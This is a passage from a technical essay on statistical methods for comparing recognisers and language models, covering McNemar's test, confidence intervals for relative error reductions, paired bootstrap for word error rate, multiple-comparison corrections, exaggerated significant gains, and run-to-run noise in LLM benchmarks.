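Two systems can also have the same error rate without being interchangeable. The University of Groningen's *Confidence limits for a recognition rate p* gives an extreme case in which one recogniser gets half the characters right and the other gets the remaining half right. A program that always chose the correct recogniser for each character would make no errors.

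### Getting more out of few items

If more items are too expensive, an experimenter can get more information from each one by using a graded score instead of just right or wrong. Marcus compared recognisers on over 2,000 fricatives (sounds such as "f" and "s") cut from continuous speech. His tests used either the log probability that each recogniser gave to the correct sound, or the difference between that and the log probability it gave to the most probable wrong sound. They were more likely than McNemar's test to find a significant difference with the same number of sounds.

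However, these tests compare confidence instead of error rates, and they require probabilities that the developer of a commercial system may not release. Giving marks for partly correct answers does not require probabilities, but the conclusion is then about average marks.

Language models offer another option, because they can answer the same question several times. Mandujano Reyes, following Miller, splits a score into the model's average performance on the question and random noise in the individual answer. If each model gives K independent answers to each of n questions, then

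variance of the observed difference = ( question variance + noise variance / K ) / n

Here the question variance measures how much the models' true difference varies from question to question. Suppose it is 0.06 and the noise variance is 0.10. These are the requirements for detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power:

| Answers per question | Questions needed | Answers needed from each model |
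|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,140 | 3,140 |
| 4 | 1,670 | 6,680 |
| Unlimited | 1,180 | Unlimited |

Collecting several answers to each question reduces the number of questions needed but increases the total number of answers, so it is worthwhile only if a new question costs much more than another answer. At least 1,180 questions are still needed, however many answers are collected for each, so 15 competition problems are too few even with a hundred answers to each.

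The test should use each question's average score, with a paired t-test in place of McNemar's test. The majority vote in the DRBENCHER comparison discards some of the extra information, since one correct answer out of three counts the same as none. It also measures something slightly different from average accuracy, which is why a lead of 1.7 points became 3.0 points by majority vote. Lowering a model's randomness setting would also reduce the noise, but Mandujano Reyes advises against it because the model would then differ from the one people use.

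Harder items help when both systems get nearly everything right. If B also halved A's errors on items that A fails 20% of the time, 500 items would produce at least 50 disagreements instead of five. But items can be too hard. In the DRBENCHER comparison, the likely split implies that both models failed about 200 of the 268 questions, so about three quarters of the benchmark didn't help distinguish them.

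Hard questions are also difficult to write correctly. Human reviewers found faults in 86 of the 354 questions that Lee and colleagues first generated, leaving 268. A wrong answer key usually makes both systems fail the question, and can even penalise the better one.

The choice of hard items can also bias the comparison. Lee and colleagues discarded questions that one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered correctly in at least half of ten attempts. That is reasonable for comparing other models, but it would be unfair to gpt-oss-120b, which did badly on every remaining question. Experimenters should therefore choose hard items without using the results of either system in the comparison. Even then, a system that is better on hard items may not be better on the easier mixture found in ordinary use.

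## How should relative error reductions be compared?

In the running example, A makes 100 errors on 1,000 items and B makes 80, an absolute error reduction of 2 percentage points and a relative error reduction of 20%. When both systems answer the same items, the relative reduction depends only on the two error counts:

relative error reduction = 1 − (B's errors / A's errors)

The relative size of an absolute error reduction depends on the baseline. Lowering the error rate by one percentage point removes a fifth of the errors if the baseline's error rate is 5%, but only a twenty-fifth if it is 25%. Williams uses these two baselines to argue that the smallest difference worth caring about depends on how accurate the classifiers already are.

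The absolute reduction is the better guide to practical consequences. With an absolute reduction of 0.02, replacing A with B avoids one error in every 50 items on average. A reduction of one percentage point prevents ten errors per thousand items whatever the baseline, and if every error costs the same to correct, it also saves the same amount of money.

The relative reduction is the fraction of the old system's error rate that the new system eliminates. NCSS's *Two Correlated Proportions (McNemar Test)*, a chapter of a statistics manual, notes that few people would care about a fall from 40% to 39.9%, but that a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, also 0.1 percentage points, halves the rate. The manual adds that a rate of 2% cannot fall by more than 2 points, so absolute reductions must shrink as error rates approach zero.

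### Easy items and faulty items

A strong argument for the relative measure is that easy items do not affect it. If a benchmark's designers add 1,000 questions that both systems get right, the absolute reduction halves even though neither system has changed, while the relative reduction stays at 20%.

Faulty items do affect it, because a wrong answer key usually makes every system fail. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 items are faulty in this way and both systems fail all of them:

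| Test set | A's errors | B's errors | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 items | 100 (10%) | 80 (8%) | 2.0 points | 20% |
| With 1,000 easy items added | 100 (5%) | 80 (4%) | 1.0 point | 20% |
| With 30 faulty items removed | 70 (7.2%) | 50 (5.2%) | 2.1 points | 29% |

The p-value from McNemar's test is the same in all three rows because the discordant items are the same. The absolute reduction hardly changes when the faulty items are removed, since they count equally against both systems. Williams derives a similar result for predictions of a numerical quantity, where random noise in the correct answers adds the same amount to both systems' average squared error, so it cancels in the difference but not in the ratio.

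The distortion gets worse as systems improve. If 3% of the items are faulty and the baseline has an error rate of 4%, even a perfect system would show a relative reduction of only 25%. Faults are not rare in new benchmarks. In DRBENCHER, for example, 86 of 354 questions were rejected. Researchers who know roughly how many faulty items remain should report the relative reduction both with and without those items. Whoever looks for the faults should not know which system failed which item, or the corrections could favour one system.

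Another weakness of relative measures is that they depend on whether the researcher counts errors or correct answers. B gets 920 items right and A gets 900, which is a relative improvement of 2.2% in accuracy. The same result is a 20% relative reduction in errors, so "a relative improvement of 20%" means little unless the writer says what changed by 20%.

### A confidence interval for the ratio

The interval is easiest to calculate for the logarithm of the ratio of B's errors to A's. Going from 100 errors to 80 is a fall of 20%, while going from 80 to 100 is a rise of 25%, but on a logarithmic scale both are changes of 0.223. The logarithm of a ratio also tends to be closer to normally distributed than the ratio itself.

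Let E_A and E_B be the two systems' errors on n independent items, and let E_AB be the number of items that both get wrong. A small change in the logarithm of a count is about equal to the proportional change in the count, which gives these approximations:

variance of log E_A ≈ 1/E_A − 1/n

variance of log E_B ≈ 1/E_B − 1/n

covariance of the two ≈ E_AB / (E_A × E_B) − 1/n

The variance of the difference between the logarithms is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The 1/n terms cancel, leaving

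variance of log(E_B / E_A) ≈ (E_A + E_B − 2E_AB) / (E_A × E_B)

Adding the two systems' errors counts every shared error twice, so subtracting 2E_AB leaves only the discordant items. The result is

variance of log(E_B / E_A) ≈ (discordant items) / (A's errors × B's errors)

Lachin (2000) uses this formula in a program that accompanies a biostatistics textbook. The R code for *The Wald confidence interval for the ratio of paired probabilities* (contingencytables, 2024) also uses it.

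With 30 items that only A gets wrong and 10 that only B gets wrong, the variance is 40 / (100 × 80) = 0.005 and the standard error is 0.071. Multiplying and dividing the ratio of 0.8 by e^(1.96 × 0.071), or 1.149, gives limits of 0.70 and 0.92. The 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction is therefore 8% to 30%. The other overlaps give different intervals around the same 20%:

| Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Standard error of the log ratio | 95% interval for the relative reduction |
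|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.050 | 12% to 27% |
| 30 | 10 | 0.071 | 8% to 30% |
| 92 | 72 | 0.143 | −6% to 40% |

The interval excludes zero almost exactly when McNemar's test is significant, so the relative reduction needs no separate test. If a paper gives only the two error totals, a reader has to assume that the two systems' errors are independent, which gives the result in the last row.

All three intervals are wide. Even with four times as many items and the same proportions, the middle interval would run from 14% to 25%, so reporting "a 20.4% reduction" would give more digits than the data support.

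McNemar's test uses only the discordant items, but the interval for the relative reduction also requires the number of shared errors. An example in Lachin's program, from a diabetes trial's data on pregnancies, has discordant counts of 31 and 14. Lachin entered dummy numbers for the agreements and added a comment telling users to ignore the ratio. If the discordant counts were errors made by only one of two systems, and both systems made another 10 errors on the same items, the relative reduction would be 41%. With 100 shared errors, it would be 13%. The p-value from McNemar's test is 0.011 in both cases.

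Software for McNemar's test often prints an odds ratio, which is the number of items only A gets wrong divided by the number only B gets wrong. It is 3 for the 30–10 split and 1.28 for the 92–72 split, although the relative reduction is 20% in both. An odds ratio calculated from the two systems' total errors approximates the ratio of their error rates when errors are rare, but this one does not, although NCSS's manual suggests that it does.

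### More accurate intervals

The simple formula slightly understates the uncertainty. Nam (2009), in *Efficient interval estimation of a ratio of marginal probabilities in matched‐pair data*, notes that intervals of this kind are too short and contain the true ratio less often than their stated confidence level implies.

In 2002, Jun-mo Nam and William Blackwelder published a method that tests every possible value of the true ratio and keeps the values that the data do not reject. In its simpler form, the test of a ratio φ is

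z = (E_B − φ × E_A) / √(φ × discordant items)

When φ = 1, this is McNemar's z-score apart from its sign. NCSS recommends a more elaborate form that re-estimates the probabilities of the two kinds of disagreement for each φ. Bonett and Price (2006), in *Confidence Intervals for a Ratio of Binomial Proportions Based on Paired Data*, proposed intervals that are easier to compute. Their method combines a Wilson interval for each system, and they report that the results are at least as good as Nam and Blackwelder's.

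For the 30–10 split, the version of the Bonett–Price method in *The Bonett-Price hybrid Wilson score confidence interval*, from the R package contingencytables, also gives 8% to 30%. The methods differ more when errors are few. In the study of 21 children that Fagerland and colleagues used, the two totals were 8 and 2, with disagreements of 7 and 1. Treated as errors, these totals give a relative reduction of 75%. The simple interval runs from 0% to 94% and the Bonett–Price interval from 8% to 93%. *Paired contrasts*, the guide to the R package ratesci, recommends a corrected version of the Nam–Blackwelder method, which gives 7% to 96%. With so few errors, all three intervals are too wide to show the size of the reduction with much precision.

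### Relative reductions in word error rate

A transcript can contain several errors, so the formula based on discordant items does not apply to WER. The paired bootstrap still works if it calculates the relative reduction in WER, rather than the difference, on each resampled test set.

Liu and Peng used this procedure to compare two recognisers on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings with one test set of clear speech and one of more difficult speech. These are their results when they resampled whole speakers:

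| | Clear speech | Difficult speech |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline WER | 3.77% | 10.10% |
| New WER | 3.25% | 8.13% |
| Absolute reduction | 0.52 points (0.32 to 0.71) | 1.97 points (1.44 to 2.63) |
| Relative reduction | 13.8% (8.9% to 18.0%) | 19.5% (15.6% to 23.5%) |

The program has to recalculate the baseline's errors for every resampled test set. When a resampled set contains more of the hardest speakers, the baseline makes more errors and the new system also avoids more of them, so the relative reduction varies less than it would if the baseline's errors were fixed. Dividing both ends of the interval for the absolute reduction by the baseline WER therefore makes the interval too wide. On the difficult speech, this gives 14.3% to 26.0%, about 1.5 times as wide as the correct interval.

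On the difficult speech, resampling speakers instead of single utterances made the confidence interval 2.2 times as wide for the absolute error reduction, but only 1.6 times as wide for the relative reduction. The relative reduction was more consistent from speaker to speaker, so it probably better predicts how the system will do with new speakers.

### Two reductions from one baseline

Suppose a third system, C, makes 85 errors on the same 1,000 items. It corrects 45 of A's errors and introduces 30 new ones, while B corrects 30 and introduces 10. The plain chi-square version of McNemar's test gives these results:

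| Comparison | Discordant items | Relative reduction | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 30 and 10 | 20% | 8% to 30% | 0.0016 |
| C against A | 45 and 30 | 15% | −2% to 29% | 0.083 |
| B against C | 20 and 15 | 6% | −8% to 18% | 0.40 |

The direct comparison provides almost no evidence that B is better than C, even though B is significantly better than the baseline and C is not. C alone is wrong on 20 items and B alone on 15, a split that chance would easily produce.

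B and C disagree on 35 items, the fewest that their results against A allow. This minimum occurs when C corrects every error that B corrects and makes every new error that B makes. Any other arrangement would have more disagreements with the same net difference of five, and so a larger p-value. A researcher who knew only the first two rows could therefore have concluded that B's lead over C was not significant.

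Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, make the general point that even a large gap between two p-values can come from a small, non-significant difference between the underlying quantities. They distinguish this from the familiar complaint that any cut-off is arbitrary, so that p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 hardly differ. A blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, gives an example with two independent experiments that find effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first effect is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it is not significant (z = 1.1).

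The mistake is common even when the comparison is an article's main claim. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 articles whose titles claimed that something affected males and females differently. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested each sex separately and treated a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other as a difference. Only 48 articles reported a direct comparison that supported the title. Machine learning researchers can make the same mistake when they claim that a method helps large models but not small ones, or hard questions but not easy ones.

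For two reductions from one baseline on the same items, the direct comparison is simple because the baseline cancels:

(B's errors / A's errors) / (C's errors / A's errors) = B's errors / C's errors

B's relative reduction is therefore larger than C's exactly when B makes fewer errors than C, so McNemar's test on B and C can be used for both comparisons. In medical research, *The Epidemiologic Comparison of Two Correlated Relative Risks* addresses the corresponding problem of two treatments with one control group. Its test subtracts the covariance that the shared control group creates. Without that subtraction, the standard error for B and C would be 0.118 instead of 0.072.

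### Different baselines and different test sets

Suppose one laboratory lowers its error rate from 20% to 15%, a relative reduction of 25%, and another lowers its error rate from 12% to 10.2%, a relative reduction of 15%. The first laboratory achieved the larger reduction, but its final system is still worse. Someone choosing between the two final systems should ignore the baselines and compare the systems on the same items.

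Choosing between the methods is harder because the first laboratory's weaker baseline may have left many errors that almost any change would correct. If all four systems answered the same items, a bootstrap can resample the items, recalculate both reductions each time and give an interval for the difference between them. But even a clear difference could come from the baselines rather than the methods, so the experimenter has to apply both methods to the same baseline to separate the two effects.

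With two separate test sets, the results are independent and there is no covariance to subtract. *Epidemiology of Rounding Error* gives the formula for comparing two ratios from independent samples:

z = (difference between the log ratios) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A reader can recover each standard error from a published interval by converting the limits to ratios, subtracting their logarithms and dividing by 3.92. For Liu and Peng's two test sets, which have different speakers, this gives standard errors of 0.027 and 0.025. The difference between the log ratios is 0.069, so z = 1.87 and the p-value is 0.06. The results therefore suggest that the new recogniser removed a larger share of the errors on difficult speech, but the difference is not significant. With the intervals that ignore speakers, the p-value would have been 0.013.

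The absolute gain was clearly larger on difficult speech, with a z-score of about 4.5. Both results are correct. The new recogniser removed more errors per hundred words on difficult speech mostly because the old one made more errors there.

### Averaging reductions

Papers that use several test sets often report the average of the relative reductions. This can even get the direction of the change wrong:

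| | A's errors | B's errors | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test set | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Second test set | 200 | 220 | −10% |
| Average of the two reductions | | | 20% |
| Errors pooled | 210 | 225 | −7% |

B makes 15 more errors than A, yet its average relative reduction is 20%. The pooled figure also averages the two reductions, but it weights each one by the baseline's error count on that test set. The first test set therefore gets a weight of 10/210. The plain average gives it a weight of 1/2, even though chance could easily have produced its reduction of five errors.

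A plain average also depends on which system is the baseline. Suppose A makes 10 errors on one test set and 20 on another, while B makes 20 and 10. With A as the baseline, B makes 100% more errors on the first set and 50% fewer on the second, an average of 25% more. With B as the baseline, A also makes 25% more errors on average, so each system appears worse than the other. Averaging the logarithms of the error ratios avoids this contradiction, because log 2 and log ½ add up to zero.

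Pooling is right for someone who cares about the total number of errors and whose own material resembles the combined test sets. But a very large or difficult test set can dominate the total. If the test sets represent languages or types of task that matter equally, it is better to average each system's error rates over the test sets and then calculate one relative reduction. On LibriSpeech, the average WER fell from 6.94% to 5.69%, a reduction of 18.0%, whereas the average of the two separate reductions is 16.6%.

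### Successive reductions multiply

If one improvement removes 20% of the errors and the next removes 15% of those that remain, the total reduction is not 35%. The first leaves 80 errors out of 100, and the second leaves 85% of those 80, or 68. The total reduction is 32%:

total reduction = 1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.15) = 0.32

Ten successive error reductions of 10% remove about 65% of the original errors, because they leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Adding the percentages would wrongly give a reduction of 100%.

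The multiplication is exact when each reduction is measured from the system produced by the previous step and all the systems answer the same items. It does not apply to two methods tested separately against one baseline. In the three-system example, B reduces errors by 20% and C by 15%, but combining the methods would not necessarily remove 32% of the errors, because all 30 errors that B corrects are among the 45 that C corrects.

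Multiplying reductions from different test sets is also risky, because the error reduction between the same two recognisers was 13.8% on one part of LibriSpeech and 19.5% on the other. The safest way to measure progress over several steps is to run the first and last systems on one test set. The ratio of their errors includes every step between them, and one paired interval describes its uncertainty.

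### What a report should state

A report of a relative reduction should always include the two error rates and name the baseline. If each item is either right or wrong, it should also give the number of items and both discordant counts. One sentence is enough: "A made 100 errors on 1,000 items and B made 80, a relative reduction of 20% (95% confidence interval 8% to 30%), with only A wrong on 30 items and only B wrong on 10." A reader can use these figures to reconstruct the two-by-two table, run any version of McNemar's test and calculate the interval for the absolute reduction.

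For WER, the report should give the number of words, both systems' total errors, the paired bootstrap interval and the unit the bootstrap resampled. If there are several test sets, it should list the errors on each one and say how it combined them. With three or more systems, a table that compares each one only with the baseline doesn't let readers compare the others with one another. The researchers should release every system's result on every item, or its error count and the speaker for every utterance, so that readers can compare any two systems directly.

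## How much of an apparent improvement is noise?

A p-value depends on the ratio of a gain to its standard error, and very different results can have the same ratio, so it does not measure how much of the gain is noise. In the running example, B beats A by 2 points with a p-value of 0.0016. This does not mean that luck produced only 0.16% of the gain, or that the true gain is close to 2 points. To estimate the noise, a researcher also needs to know how large real gains of this kind usually are.

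### The expected share of noise

Imagine a laboratory that compares many new systems with a baseline. Each observed gain is the true gain plus an error that comes from sampling variation. If the true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of t, and the errors are unrelated to them and have a standard deviation of SE, the observed gains have a variance of t² + SE². The errors contribute SE² of this. If both quantities are normally distributed, errors also make up that fraction of any one observed gain, on average:

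expected noise share = SE² / (SE² + t²)

In the running example with large overlap, the standard error is 0.63 points and its square is 0.40. If t is 1 point, the expected noise share is 0.40 / 1.40, or 29%. The best estimate of the true gain is therefore 1.4 points instead of 2, and the true gain has a 95% probability of lying between 0.4 and 2.5 points. With a standard error of 1.28 points, as in the unpaired comparison, the expected noise share is 62%. The best estimate is then 0.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 2.3.

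The share is an average over many comparisons. In any single comparison, luck may have contributed a larger share of the improvement or made a real gain look smaller.

Here are three results with the same p-value, again with t at 1 point:

| Observed gain | Standard error | p-value | Expected noise share | Best estimate of the true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.25 | 0.046 | 6% | 0.47 points |
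| 2 points | 1 | 0.046 | 50% | 1.0 points |
| 4 points | 2 | 0.046 | 80% | 0.8 points |

The 4-point gain probably reflects a smaller real improvement than the 2-point gain. A test that noisy often produces 4-point gains by chance, and real gains of 4 points are very rare if t is 1.

### Where could t come from?

The answer depends heavily on t:

| | t = 0.5 points | t = 1 point | t = 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
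| Standard error of 0.63 | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Standard error of 1.28 | 87% | 62% | 29% |

The best source for estimating t² is a laboratory's own record of every variant it has tried, including the failures. The estimate is the average squared gain minus the average squared standard error. Published gains are a worse source because papers mostly report successes.

Independent re-tests avoid some of this bias. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested models that various groups had made by further training a small DeepSeek model on mathematics. Seven of these were intended to improve accuracy. On the 500 problems in MATH500, their gains over the original model were −0.8, −0.7, 0.2, 1.7, 1.7, 2.9 and 3.0 points. The average squared gain is 3.5. Noise accounts for roughly 0.9 of that, which leaves 2.6, so t is about 1.6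 points.

That estimate is rough because it comes from only seven models, which share a baseline and a set of questions. Their gains also averaged 1.1 points rather than zero, and when real gains average m, the noise share applies to the observed gain minus m. The value of t also depends on the benchmark and the kind of change. The same seven models varied much more on a set of 30 harder problems.

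Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, insist that the assumed size of an effect should come from outside the study. They reject the common practice of using the estimate from the study itself or from a small pilot, which is likely to be too high if it looked interesting enough to pursue. They also reject another common choice, the smallest effect that would matter in practice, because an effect that large may not be plausible.

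When there is no direct evidence, they suggest comparing the effect with a known large one. Heavy smoking shortens life by about eight years, so they doubt an estimate that a policy affecting air pollution in part of China shortened lives by 5.5 years. Speech researchers could reason the same way. The best word error rate on NIST's broadcast news tests fell by 2.7 points between 1997 and 1998, while several laboratories worked on many improvements. A typical gain of 3 points from one small adjustment would therefore have been hard to believe.

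### Significant gains are too large on average

Publishing only significant results inflates the reported gains. Suppose the true gain is 0.5 points and the standard error is 0.63. An observed gain must exceed 1.96 × 0.63, or 1.24 points, to be significant, which happens about 12% of the time. The significant gains are all at least 2.5 times the true gain, and on average about three times.

Gelman and Carlin call this exaggeration a Type M error, for magnitude, and a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S error, for sign. If D is the true gain divided by its standard error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

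probability of a significant result = Φ(D − 1.96) + Φ(−D − 1.96)

The first term covers significant results in the right direction and the second covers those in the wrong direction. The share of significant results with the wrong sign is the second term divided by the sum. Gelman and Carlin calculate the exaggeration by simulation, drawing many estimates and averaging the significant ones. For normally distributed estimates, the results are:

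| True gain, in standard errors | Power | Average exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 times | about one in a million |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 times | less than 0.01% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 times | 9% |

Their most extreme example is a study of 2,972 people that found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child (p = 0.015). Earlier research on the sex ratio suggested that any true difference was well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a significant estimate would be about eight times too large and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

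Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, notes a tension between Gelman and Carlin's firm recommendation of these calculations and Gelman's statement that he would not use them in practice. Gelman (2016) had explained in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* that he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance. These positions are consistent because the exaggeration comes from discarding non-significant results. A researcher who reports every estimate with its interval does not create it, but readers of a literature that favours significant results still have to allow for it.

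### Choosing the best of several variants

A laboratory can inflate a gain by trying several variants and reporting the best. If ten variants are all only as good as the baseline and their errors are independent, the best will appear 1.5 standard errors better on average, or about 1 point if the standard error is 0.63 points. It will appear significantly better than the baseline 22% of the time. With 100 variants, the best one's average lead rises to 2.5 standard errors, which corresponds to p = 0.012.

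Variants compared with the same baseline do not have fully independent errors, because a baseline that does badly by chance makes all of them look better. If their gains have a correlation of 0.5 as a result, the best of ten leads by 1.1 standard errors, instead of the 1.5 for independent gains.

The laboratory can remove the bias by testing the chosen variant and the baseline on new items. It can also apply the noise-share formula to the original result. If t describes all the variants the laboratory tried and their errors are independent, the formula needs no further correction for choosing the winner, because each variant's estimate depends only on its own gain. If the ten variants are all equal to the baseline, t is zero and the noise share is 100%. Estimating t only from earlier winners would make it too high and leave some of the bias.

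### Six models and fifteen comparisons

When a table lists several models, readers may compare every pair, and each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs at the 0.05 level. At least one pair was significant in 19% of 2,000 simulations. Six independent tests would have given 26%, but tests that share a model tend to produce false alarms together. The Bonferroni correction lowered the rate to 4%.

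The study tested six small models on MMLU-Pro, with accuracies from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and three after it. At a typical standard error of 1.28 points, a gap must be about 2.5 points to be significant on its own and about 3.8 points after a Bonferroni correction.

Holm's correction found the same three pairs significantly different. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 15, the next with 0.05 / 14 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It protects against false alarms as well as Bonferroni's correction does and never finds fewer differences, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's.

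One of the three pairs was borderline. In the analysis with effects for subjects and questions, its p-value was 0.0034, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0033.

Most of the five differences that were significant before correction are probably real, because if all six models were equally good, the 15 uncorrected tests would produce 0.75 false alarms on average. Two of the five lost significance after correction, and Mandujano Reyes concludes that they cannot be distinguished from noise. That reads too much into the correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm among all 15 tests.

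It is more useful to estimate how much of the variance between the scores is noise. Mandujano Reyes also ran an analysis of variance, a single test of whether all six models are equal. Its F statistic is the ratio of the variance between the models' scores to the variance that noise alone would produce. F was 4.45, so noise makes up about 1/4.45, or 22%, of the variance between the scores. Shrinking every gap by 22% reduces the largest from 5.3 to 4.1 points. The two disputed gaps, of about 3.6 and 3.3 points, become 2.8 and 2.6, and the chance that either has the wrong sign is about 1%. These figures use a value of t estimated from the six scores, which are too few to estimate it precisely.

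### The p-values that two scores allow

Readers usually see only the scores. Two of the six models, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B-Chat, scored 29.1% and 27.1%, or about 436 and 406 correct answers out of 1,497. These totals are compatible with a huge range of p-values:

| Overlap of correct answers | Only Mistral right | Only Yi right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30 | 0 | 0.000000002 |
| Just enough for significance | 132 | 102 | 0.05 |
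| Typical of the six models | 199 | 169 | 0.12 |
| Expected if results were independent | 318 | 288 | 0.22 |
| None | 436 | 406 | 0.30 |

The difference is significant only if the models disagree on at most 234 questions (16% of the total). The standard error of 1.28 points implies that pairs of these models typically disagreed on about 370 questions, so p = 0.12 is the most realistic figure. If t is 1 point, noise is expected to account for 62% of the apparent improvement.

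*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives a rule of thumb for readers without item-level results. The rule, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that on many benchmarks the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. This holds exactly when both scores have the same standard error and the models' results have a correlation of 0.5. For Mistral and Yi, the rule gives a standard error of 1.17 points and a p-value of 0.09. Both figures are slightly too low because the typical correlation between the six models was only about 0.37.

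### Running the same model again

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* distinguishes prediction noise, which is the randomness in a model's answers, from data noise, which is the variation from the choice of questions. When each model answers each question once, McNemar's test accounts for both if the randomness is independent across questions. Random answers create extra disagreements between the models, which increase the standard error.

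Hochlehnert and colleagues measured prediction noise by running nine small models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems. One set has only 30 problems, from the 2024 AIME competition, and another has 40, from the 2023 AMC. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. If a model answers the 30 problems independently, the standard deviation cannot exceed 9.1 points, and none in their main results is above 9.0. The larger figures may instead be the range between runs. Either way, one run is weak evidence of a model's accuracy on 30 problems, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

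They recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, but more runs do not reduce the data noise from the choice of problems. The original DeepSeek model averaged 28.7% on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The total standard error for a single run is √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or 8.3 points, so the choice of problems contributes √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the 4.8 to 1.5 but does not change the 6.7, so the total falls only to 6.9. Error bars that describe only the variation between runs are therefore far too narrow for a claim about mathematics problems in general.

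Part of the 6.7 cancels when two models answer the same problems, but not always enough. LIMR, which was made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, scored 10.0 points higher than the original on AIME 2024, averaged over ten runs. That is more than six times the standard error from randomness in the models' answers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, LIMR scored 0.9 points lower than the original. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such reversals to overfitting, meaning that the developers or the training had adapted to the older problems. With so few problems, the choice of questions could also have contributed. More runs on AIME 2024 could not have revealed either cause.

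Averaging helps most when two models are so similar that most of the data noise cancels. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives approximate figures for two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
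| Paired, many answers averaged | 2–4 points |

The paper also uses SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. A paired comparison with one answer per task gave a z-score of 1.7. Averaging each task's results over five successive versions of each model roughly doubled it, to 3.5. Averaging five independent results would reduce pure prediction noise by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, so nearly all the noise in the single-answer comparison was prediction noise.

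Researchers usually measure prediction noise by repeating the whole evaluation a few times and taking the standard deviation of the total scores, which wastes most of the information. A better method is to calculate the variance of the answers to each question separately, average these variances and divide by the number of questions. With 100 questions and five runs, this method estimates the variance about 22 times as precisely. Hochlehnert and colleagues took the standard deviation of the totals from three runs of MATH500, so it is not surprising that their figures for similar models range from 0.1 to 1.9 points.

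Hardware and software add more variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's average AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points between clusters. Random variation in the model's answers would typically produce a range of about 4 points between five averages of ten runs, so the hardware probably had a real effect. Their evidence on software is weaker. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, but each figure is an average of only three runs, so the gap could easily be chance.

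### Training the same model again

Retraining a model with a different random seed (the number that starts a computer's random choices) can change its answers to many questions at once, and an item-level test does not account for this. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog post about machine translation, reports that a paired bootstrap found one of two models superior, with p = 0.03, although they differed only in their seed.

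If two models trained by the same method with different seeds differ with a p-value of 0.03, the difference may be real, but the training method cannot have caused it. A single p-value of this size is also only weak evidence that seeds matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared many pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences were more common than chance would explain on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, but less common on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. The effect of the seed therefore has to be measured for each benchmark.

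For a claim about training methods, the noise-share formula needs a larger standard error:

SE² = variance from the test items + (s_A² / number of models trained with method A) + (s_B² / number trained with method B)

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of true accuracy between models trained with the same method. If both are 0.5 points and the laboratory trains one model with each method, the squared standard error in the running example rises from 0.40 to 0.90. With t at 1 point, the noise share rises from 29% to 47%. Training five models with each method would lower the share to 33%.

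### How large did a gain have to be in 2012?

Researchers have long used rules of thumb, such as treating a gain of half a point in machine translation as significant. Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, checked such rules on five language tasks. To get enough systems to compare, they drew new training sets at random from the original one and trained a system on each. They then confirmed the patterns on systems entered in public competitions. Reading-group notes by ÚFAL (2013), a linguistics institute in Prague, list the gains they found necessary for p < 0.05. These are three of them:

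| Task and measure | Test set | Related systems | Unrelated systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | 2,034 sentences | 0.28 points | 0.37 points |
| Grammatical parsing (accuracy) | 690 sentences | 1.20 points | 1.51 points |
| Matching words between translations (alignment error rate) | 100 sentences | 0.50 points | 1.12 points |

As expected, related systems need smaller gains to reach significance, and larger test sets reduce the gain needed for all systems. The rules of thumb were fairly accurate for a fixed test set.

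These thresholds go out of date, however, because they depend on how the systems of their time behave. Card and colleagues' later estimate of 75% power to detect a one-point BLEU difference on 2,000 sentences implies a threshold of about 0.7 points, nearly twice the 2012 figure for unrelated systems. A researcher who has the systems' outputs has no reason to rely on an old threshold.

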